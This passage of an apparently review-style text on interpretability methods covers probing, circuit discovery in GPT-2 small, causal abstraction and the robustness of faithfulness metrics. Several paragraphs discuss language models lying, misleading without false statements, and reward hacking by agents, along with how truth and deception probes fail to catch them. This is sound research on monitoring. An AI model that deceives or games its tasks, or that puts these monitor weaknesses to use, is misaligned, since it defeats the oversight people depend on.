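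A second method used the same classifiers to switch the activation to the opposite value instead of deleting the information. Its completeness was 1.00, and its selectivity was only slightly lower than INLP's (0.72 against 0.78). After this edit, BERT chose the wrong verb form almost every time. More complete edits tended to change BERT's behaviour more, so a weak effect after INLP may be due to an incomplete edit. However, INLP's low completeness score may be partly an artefact. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the checking probes had not been trained on anything like an activation with number removed. Swapping one value for another avoids this problem and is probably the better test when a concept has a natural opposite.

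What a probe's success shows depends on when the probe is applied, as well as on the layer. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had a model work through nested true-or-false expressions step by step. Linear probes could read an intermediate answer long after the model had computed it. A stricter measure of separability, based on how few random dimensions are enough to separate the true cases from the false ones, rose just before the model wrote the answer, fell, and rose again when a later step needed it. This suggests that much of what a probe can retrieve at a given moment is left over from earlier work, though the separability measure is itself only correlated with use.

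### Does the probe track the named concept?

A model can use a direction that represents something other than the property the researcher labeled it with. Truth is hard to isolate because many other properties correlate with it. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small nonlinear networks as probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then tested them on a subject left out of training. When that subject was scientific facts, the probes were 81–83% accurate, which looks like evidence that they detected truth in general.

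The researchers then negated the facts, turning "the earth orbits the sun" into "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated facts was 37–41%, worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by negation would classify each negated statement the same way as the original and score about 18%, so these probes responded to negation somewhat, but their outputs did not reliably match the negated statements' truth. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

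More negations might fix this failure, but not the deeper problem that researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear to them. Among such statements, the true ones are almost the same as the ones that are commonly believed, easy to verify or acceptable to say in public. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe could track any of these properties instead of truth and still pass, and that ruling them all out requires statements that are hard to label.

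Doing without truth labels didn't help in their tests. A method called Contrast-Consistent Search takes pairs made of a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities it gives to the statement and its negation. The first term makes the two add up to 1, and the second pushes them towards 0 and 1. Truth satisfies both conditions, but so does "contains no negation". In two of the three layers that Levinstein and Herrmann tried, the probes gave nearly 1 to the plain statements and nearly 0 to the negated ones. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

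Researchers can still rule out a specific alternative to truth as what a probe detects, by building data in which truth and the alternative disagree. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on eight published linear probes for truth, lies or deception. One test separates truth from following instructions. The model gets a sum, 7 + 6, and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false one, "[11]", follows it. A second test makes false answers the more likely continuation, and a third gives the model a character who privately believes something false. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

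The training data explain much of this. Several of the probes came from datasets in which honest and dishonest answers followed different instructions, so a probe could learn to detect the instruction. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts, adding answers that conflicted with the instructions, and it passed all three tests. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes had also improved once their training data included opposite kinds of comparison. Both results suggest that the models do represent something close to truth and that the earlier probes failed mostly because of bad data. But the tests rule out only three alternatives to truth, and the new probe could still be detecting a fourth.

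Lies that a model has learned in training may be harder to detect than lies it tells on request. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors, two of them activation probes. When prompts told models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to state the opposite of a hidden belief, both probes did much worse. Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false.

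The evidence is more encouraging for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut, such as finding the answer key, instead of doing the task. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes a direction computed by difference in means from simple synthetic code examples. A direction that tracked only a quirk of that code should not respond to anything in particular in other text. Goodfire searched ordinary web text for the passages that activated the direction most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-conversion program that cheated by hiding information it would need later.

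These passages share almost nothing with the training examples except the idea of gaming a test, so they are better evidence of the direction's meaning than accuracy on more synthetic code would be. But they show only what the direction responds to most strongly, and a direction can respond to other things at moderate strength. They are also about cheating, whereas a monitor has to detect a model that is cheating.

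Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs of three large open models on three benchmarks for AI agents. It reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a second model misses when it reads the agent's reasoning. The truth probes failed on a much smaller change, from positive to negated statements. However, Goodfire's description of reward hacking is broad and includes recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. A probe could therefore do well partly by detecting that the model knows it is being tested. Comparing honest and dishonest runs in which the model shows the same awareness of the test would help to show how far the probe detects dishonesty rather than that awareness.

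### When a probe fails

A linear probe may fail because the network stores the information in a form that no linear probe can read, or because the researcher chose the wrong label, as with black and white in Othello. Lee and colleagues' survey lists several kinds of nonlinear representation. In one, an older type of language model stores a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion.

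A linear probe can miss a concept that a nonlinear probe detects perfectly. Suppose each activation h consists of two numbers, and the activations lie evenly around a circle centered at the origin, with radius 1 when the concept is absent and radius 2 when it is present. A linear probe computes the score w · h + b. The average of w · h around either circle is zero, so the average score is b on both. The scores therefore can't all be negative on one circle and all positive on the other. A probe that adds the squares of the two numbers gets 1 on the inner circle and 4 on the outer one, which separates them perfectly.

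Nonlinear structure may be common in the middle of a network. When Canby and colleagues compared ways of editing BERT's activations, nonlinear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and a linear one was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The network's output step is linear, so information about the answer has to be linear by then, but it doesn't have to be linear earlier.

A more powerful probe can also memorise more. The nonlinear probe in Hewitt and Liang's experiment got 93% of random tags right. When only a nonlinear probe succeeds, a researcher needs a control task or a random network to check that the probe hasn't learned the task itself. Li and colleagues checked this for Othello by also running their nonlinear probe on a random network.

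### Predicting activations from concepts

Ordinary probes also have trouble separating correlated concepts. Many English words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe may predict part of speech from the word's identity, even if the network doesn't otherwise represent grammar. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an "encoding probe", a linear model that predicts the activation from many concepts at once. This is the same kind of regression that Kutluozen and colleagues used in reverse predictivity to compare networks, but here it is used to compare concepts with each other.

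The score is the unexplained variance in the activation, 1 − R². Shen and colleagues fit the model with every concept included, then refit it with one left out. If leaving out grammar makes the prediction worse while word identity is still in the model, grammar explains some variance that word identity doesn't. If it makes no difference, the activation may reflect only the words. When two concepts overlap almost completely, leaving out either one changes little because the other explains most of the same variance, so the researchers also test leaving out both.

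In BERT and in two speech models, leaving out information about grammar raised the unexplained variance even when the analysis included information about the words, though leaving out the words raised it more. This is evidence against the idea that probes detect grammar only through word identity, although a richer description of the words might account for some of the variance that grammar now explains.

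The encoding probe can also reverse the ranking that ordinary probe scores suggest. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%. These figures aren't comparable, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. At every layer, the encoding probe's prediction of the activation worsened more when speech sounds were left out than when the speaker was. In a version of the model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, the speaker explained almost everything in the top layers. Ordinary probes could still read speech sounds there, but those sounds accounted for almost none of the activation.

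An encoding probe only observes the network, so it can't show that the network uses a concept. A concept described with more numbers also has more chances to explain variance, and Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking concepts of different sizes. Unlike an ordinary probe, an encoding probe shows how much of the activation the researchers' whole list of concepts fails to explain. The remainder may come from concepts missing from the list or from nonlinear effects of those on it, and its size doesn't show which.

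## How is a circuit analysis carried out, and where does the hypothesis come in?

A circuit analysis starts from something a network can do and looks for the parts that do it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs a task called indirect object identification. One prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after the words "John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

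### The task and the counterfactual prompts

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Every filler word was a single token, so that positions lined up across sentences using the same template.

They also needed a number for how well the model does the task. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Their main measure was the logit difference:

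logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive difference means the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. If the difference is d, the right name is eᵈ times as probable. The average difference over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which corresponds to a ratio of about 35, and the right name was more probable in 99.3% of the sentences.

To find out which activations matter, the researchers had to replace them with activations that lack the relevant information. Setting them to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's usual output. Instead, they paired each sentence with a counterfactual version that has the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so nothing in the sentence indicates which name is the answer.

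As in the earlier patching example with Italy and France, the experiment can't reveal what the two prompts share, which here includes that a name should come next.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output and lets the change spread through everything downstream. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads affect each other directly, so they developed path patching, which changes only what one chosen receiver gets from one head:

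1. Run the model on the original and the counterfactual sentence, and save every head's output.
2. Run the original again with one head's output taken from the counterfactual and every other head held at its original output. Save what the receiver would get.
3. Run the original once more, change only the receiver's input to the saved value, and measure the logit difference.

The researchers began with the final output as the receiver. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching two others raised it. The first three attended mostly to "Mary", which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers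 called these three heads name movers.

The next step was to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. It then copies information, called values, mostly from the positions whose keys match best. Path patching to the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, which the researchers called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject). When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

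S-inhibition heads pass on two pieces of information, the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in activations from sentences that reversed one and kept the other. Reversing the name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position had a larger effect, lowering the difference to −0.99, which means the model preferred "John".

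Continuing backwards, they found the heads that supply this position, and ended up with seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by finding "went", the word after the first "John" |
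| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are removed |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers to check for missed copies and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They kept the eight heads with the largest effect after the ablation, excluding any already in another group. The evidence for the heads' roles is uneven. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers, and the researchers say they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

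### Scoring the circuit

The final circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues ablated all the other heads, replacing their outputs with averages over three-name sentences built from the same template. They also ablated the circuit's heads at token positions where those heads had no proposed role. The resulting logit difference differed by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance.

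Many later studies use a version of faithfulness that also accounts for how the model does with everything ablated. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the measure, here the logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 2.9 and the fully ablated model 0.5. Faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8.

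The baseline depends on the counterfactual. If the counterfactual swapped the two names, the fully ablated model would rank the wrong one higher and might score −3.5. A circuit that still scored 2.9 would then have a faithfulness of 6.4/7, or 0.91. Faithfulness scores from studies with different counterfactuals are therefore hard to compare.

Wang and colleagues added two other tests. For minimality, they checked whether every head in the circuit is needed. Each head passed because removing it, once certain other heads were gone, changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. For completeness, they checked whether the circuit and the full model respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. The two responded alike when random sets of heads or whole groups were removed. But when the researchers searched for the sets that would make the two differ most, they found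 gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something that the model can use, even though its faithfulness score was high.

### Four places where a hypothesis enters

The choice of measure determines what counts as the task. The logit difference compares only two names, so it ignores every other word the model might produce. By this measure, GPT-2 small almost never fails. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if the model's top choice is the right name, and reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. A circuit that explains the logit difference may explain little about the failures found by this stricter measure.

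Researchers who average results over many sentences assume that the model handles every sentence in the same way. Rai and colleagues called this an "unstated hypothesis" and tested it by writing variants of the same task, such as sentences with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and checked whether it was also faithful on another. For indirect object identification, they made 21 such comparisons across three models. Both circuits were faithful on the other variant in 3 comparisons, only one was in 14, and neither was in 4. A circuit found on one set of templates may therefore not explain the task in general.

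Wang and colleagues chose attention heads at particular token positions as their units, because only attention moves information between positions. They left the MLPs running throughout. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLPs that the explanation doesn't describe. Neurons are another possible unit. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers can test neurons one at a time, but need an extra method to find directions that span several neurons.

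Wang and colleagues proposed that the model's algorithm is to find all the names, discard any that appear twice and output the one that is left. This algorithm should fail when both names appear twice. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the increase. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting duplicates, although the researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

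The proposed algorithm has no step for heads that lower the right answer's score or heads that take over when others fail. Patching experiments revealed both kinds. A circuit analysis can therefore find parts that nobody predicted, but only if they affect the chosen measure on the chosen prompts.

### Automating the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit analysis into three steps. The researcher first chooses a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it, then chooses which units of the model to analyse, and finally patches repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour doesn't need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step, which is slow by hand.

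ACDC treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects each node to every later node that reads its output through the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail. ACDC starts with all of them and works from the output back to the input. For each edge in turn, it replaces the activation passing along it with the one from the counterfactual prompt. It then uses KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the model's predictions with the original ones. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently, so a larger τ gives a smaller circuit.

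Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and recovered all five component types in the published circuit.

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of every edge at once:

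change in measure ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the activation on the original prompt, e′ is the activation on the counterfactual, and the gradient ∂L/∂e is how fast the measure L changes with each number in e. If patching would change a two-number activation by [0.2, −0.1] and the gradient is [3, 1], the estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Each pair of prompts needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients. Researchers average each edge's score over many pairs and keep the highest-scoring edges.

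The estimate assumes that the measure changes linearly with the activation, which is often untrue. On one task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects. Even so, their method recovered published circuits better than ACDC overall. They suggest using it to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

Both methods still need a person to supply the task, the counterfactual prompts, the measure and the units, and the results depend on these choices. ACDC did poorly on two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms when it patched in counterfactual activations, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. It also tended to miss the two negative name movers. In Wang and colleagues' figures, their circuit has a logit difference of 4.07 without those heads, higher than the full model's 3.56.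 This suggests that ACDC missed them because a search that rewards a high logit difference doesn't favor keeping them.

Checking a search against a published circuit can also be misleading, because a circuit may include nearly all the right components and still lack a connection it needs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports an edge attribution circuit for indirect object identification that contained at least 90% of the hand-found components but had a faithfulness of 0%.

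More recent work reduces the labour further. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a single system by reinforcement learning to prune edges for 12 behaviours, then applied it to seven new ones without retraining. For one of these, choosing the right gendered pronoun, it kept 628 edges and recovered all seven components that earlier researchers had identified. The system still needs prompts and counterfactuals for each new behaviour, and Khadka says it automates only the search, not the interpretation of what each component computes.

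*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls this lack of interpretation the main drawback of automated circuit search. Language models could propose the interpretations, but well-known circuits are a poor test of this, because a model may only be remembering the right interpretation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect object circuit, names some of its heads and refers to the published study.

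### Writing the algorithm first

Researchers can also begin with a complete algorithm and search the network for its variables, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". It is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm accurately summarizes a network. The network and the algorithm must give the same output on ordinary inputs, and must also respond the same way when a researcher changes a variable in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network.

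Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The algorithm has two variables, V₁ = p and V₂ = q, and outputs true if both are true. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

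h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ plays the role of V₁. To test this, they run the network on "false, true" but take h₁ from a run on "true, true". This is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention in the causal abstraction literature. In the algorithm, the same swap makes V₁ true, so the output should be true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the output is false and the guess is wrong.

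The algorithm is right, but the researcher looked for its variables in the wrong place. The hidden neurons' values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives one coordinate equal to x₁ and the other equal to x₂. Swapping the first coordinate then produces the correct output every time.

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. It rotates the activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates with those from another input, rotates the result back and lets the run continue. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network stays fixed. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the fraction of swaps after which the two outputs match. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation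 patching in a transformed basis. The researcher supplies the algorithm, the layer to search and the number of coordinates per variable, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of coordinates.

Each search tests one algorithm, so researchers can compare competing algorithms. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on four objects, w, x, y and z, to decide whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same answer. One candidate algorithm computes the two equalities and then compares them. Another stores only the identity of w and does everything else in the last step. Both give the right answer on every input, so researchers can't tell from the network's outputs which, if either, it uses. In the first layer, the best match was 100% for the two equalities and 52%, about chance, for the identity of w. A search restricted to groups of neurons, without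 rotation, reached 60% for the two equalities.

Researchers still need to check a high score. On untrained networks whose hidden layers were far larger than their inputs, the search could raise the score above chance by exploiting random structure. A score can also be perfect when the researcher is wrong about what a variable means. Geiger and colleagues found a 100% match between BERT and an algorithm with a variable for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". They then ran a second search, which split that variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. BERT was storing the two words side by side, and they concluded that it had not encoded the relation between them at that point.

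### When the network suggests the hypothesis

Distributed alignment search can test only algorithms that someone has thought of. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the Fourier method for modular addition by inspecting a network's weights and activations. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data covered 30% of the possible pairs, and the network eventually became almost perfect on the rest.

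The first clue was that the network's internal values rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that only six of 56 frequencies were strong in the embeddings. Later parts of the network used five of those six. Attention patterns, neurons and outputs were also periodic. Nanda and colleagues therefore proposed that the network places the input numbers on circles and adds them by rotation.

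For each frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The proposed algorithm then has four steps:

1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the coordinates of two points on a circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them into the coordinates of a + b:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
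3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. The network adds up the results for all five frequencies to get the logit for c.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113, and whole turns don't change the cosine. The network needs several frequencies to separate the right answer clearly from its neighbours. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998. The network's frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, while an answer that is off by one scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2.

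Nanda and colleagues then tested the proposal. A sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing their activations with that formula increased the network's loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits clearly harmed performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. These results are much stronger evidence than the periodic patterns alone, because the proposal predicted which changes would harm the network and which wouldn't.

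The explanation applies to this network and others trained similarly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that later researchers renamed the algorithm "Clock" and that changing the training settings can produce networks that add by a different mechanism.

Even here, the researchers had to choose how to look at the numbers, because a Fourier transform reveals waves only if the inputs are in the right order. For multiplication modulo 113, the usual order is the wrong one, and earlier studies had reported that networks trained on this task use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same kind of transformer to multiply and reordered the inputs by their discrete logarithm, the power to which 3 must be raised to give each number modulo 113. This turns multiplication into addition.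 For example, 3 × 9 = 27 becomes 1 + 2 = 3, because the three numbers are 3¹, 3² and 3³. In the new order, 496 of the 512 neurons had most of their activity at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order, and the embeddings were strong at only four frequencies. Nguyen concludes that the network adds logarithms using the same trigonometry. The evidence is weaker than for addition, because Nguyen found patterns in the weights and activations but didn't test them with ablations.

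## How can a circuit explanation pass its tests and still be wrong?

A circuit explanation usually claims that certain parts of a network carry out a behaviour and that each part has a particular job. Faithfulness scores mostly test which parts matter. When researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, the parts inside it keep running, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone has described them. A circuit can therefore get a high score even if the description of its parts is wrong.

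### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, presents an early test of the description itself. The researcher draws the proposed algorithm as a diagram and matches each step to a part of the network. If two inputs give a step the same value in the algorithm, swapping the matching part's activations between them shouldn't affect the network's behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the diagram allows, all in one run.

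Suppose a network takes three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is above 3. A researcher claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C is irrelevant. To test this on the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure works backwards from the output:

1. The claimed value of D is "true", so pick a random input that also makes it true, such as (8, 0, 4).
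2. In (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3 and the second isn't. Take A's activation from a random input whose first number is above 3, such as (6, 1, 9), and B's from one whose second number isn't, such as (2, 1, 5).
3. Take C's activation from any input at all.
4. Run D on this mixture and measure how well the network still does its task.

If B really responded to the third number, the mixture would often produce the wrong answer.

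Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They scored each hypothesis by how much of the network's performance it recovered, where 100% meant the network's normal loss and 0% meant its loss with shuffled labels. Two hypotheses that named three important heads and described how some of them worked scored 84% and 88%. A hypothesis that described how all three worked scored 72%, so some of the details were wrong or incomplete.

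The second test concerned induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time. In a two-layer language model, the simple version of this explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by letting the heads match three tokens in a row instead of one and by adding several other paths for information. Removing the heads, a more common test, could not have distinguished the two explanations, because the heads matter in both.

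A false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. It can also miss parts that work against the behaviour, like the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit. On prompts where copying a name is correct, those heads only hurt performance, so a hypothesis that leaves them out may score well while overstating how much the other heads contribute. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction.

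Few researchers have adopted the method. Conmy and colleagues call it impractical for complicated hypotheses because it treats every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with most weights at zero to make them easier to understand, and reports that the circuits it found do not fully meet the standard. It uses mean ablation instead, arguing that unusual activations should harm a circuit's performance much more often than they help it.

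Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, has said that its main contribution was negative results, which led Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris suspects that others avoided the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad, and doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model. On this view, researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they do on practical tasks.

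### One circuit, several mechanisms

A circuit search that averages over many prompts can also hide that a model uses several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of connections each time.

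| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task's prompts, so the model seems to use different mechanisms. Yet the circuit from the mixed prompts does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. About its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed-prompt circuit is mostly the two circuits combined, but a researcher couldn't tell this from its faithfulness scores.

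The same thing can happen within a single task, not just between tasks as different as addition and entity binding. Rai and colleagues compared circuits between pairs of task variants for four tasks, including the indirect object identification task discussed earlier.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
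| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, but 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so the total reflects that task more than circuits in general. One-way transfer is also hard to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms.

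Within entity binding, a circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A researcher who asked only about the first object would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Rai and colleagues' remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the prompts before searching for circuits. For each prompt, it estimates how much every connection in the model contributes to the answer, then marks the connections that account for 99% of the total contribution. A standard clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar sets of marked connections. An ordinary circuit search then runs on each group separately, so the researcher no longer has to assume that all the prompts use one mechanism.

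Given a mixture of indirect object and repeated-sequence prompts, the method formed seven groups in GPT-2 small, none of which contained both tasks. It also put the two variants in different groups for all seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred. However, the researchers set the number of groups in these within-task tests, and the resulting circuits clearly divided the variants in only four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Its groups are best treated as new hypotheses, and a person still has to work out what the prompts in each one have in common.

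### What the score depends on

Faithfulness also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including whether to replace a whole component or a single connection, what to replace it with, and at which token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

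They then rescored Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using activations from another prompt instead of an average lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit typically produced a larger logit difference than the full model. This weakens the argument that mean ablation is unlikely to inflate a circuit's score.

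A circuit's score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 5 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4 and 2. Comparing the totals gives 6/6, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while scoring far above that on some prompts and far below it on others.

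Miller and colleagues argue that no single kind of ablation is the correct one, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position in a string, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries information that the program uses only to find its position in the string. Positions are the same for every string, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another string changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, which makes the same connection look essential.

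This was one of the two compiled transformers on which ACDC had done badly with counterfactual activations and perfectly with zeros. The published answer key listed the connections that matter under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a key that matched counterfactual ablation instead, ACDC and two other search methods recovered the circuit perfectly. The choice of ablation partly determines which question a researcher is answering. In the indirect object task, a researcher who uses zero ablation is studying how the model produces the right name, including how it knows that a name comes next. One who uses mean ablation takes it for granted that a name comes next and studies only how the model picks the right one.

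Other problems come from the measurement. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that once a model's accuracy is at its floor, further damage can't lower it, so a head that matters may appear to do nothing. It recommends using a continuous measure and comparing the head with matched heads on data the researcher didn't use to pick it.

Chance matters too. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each score as an estimate of an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives a margin of error of

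√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

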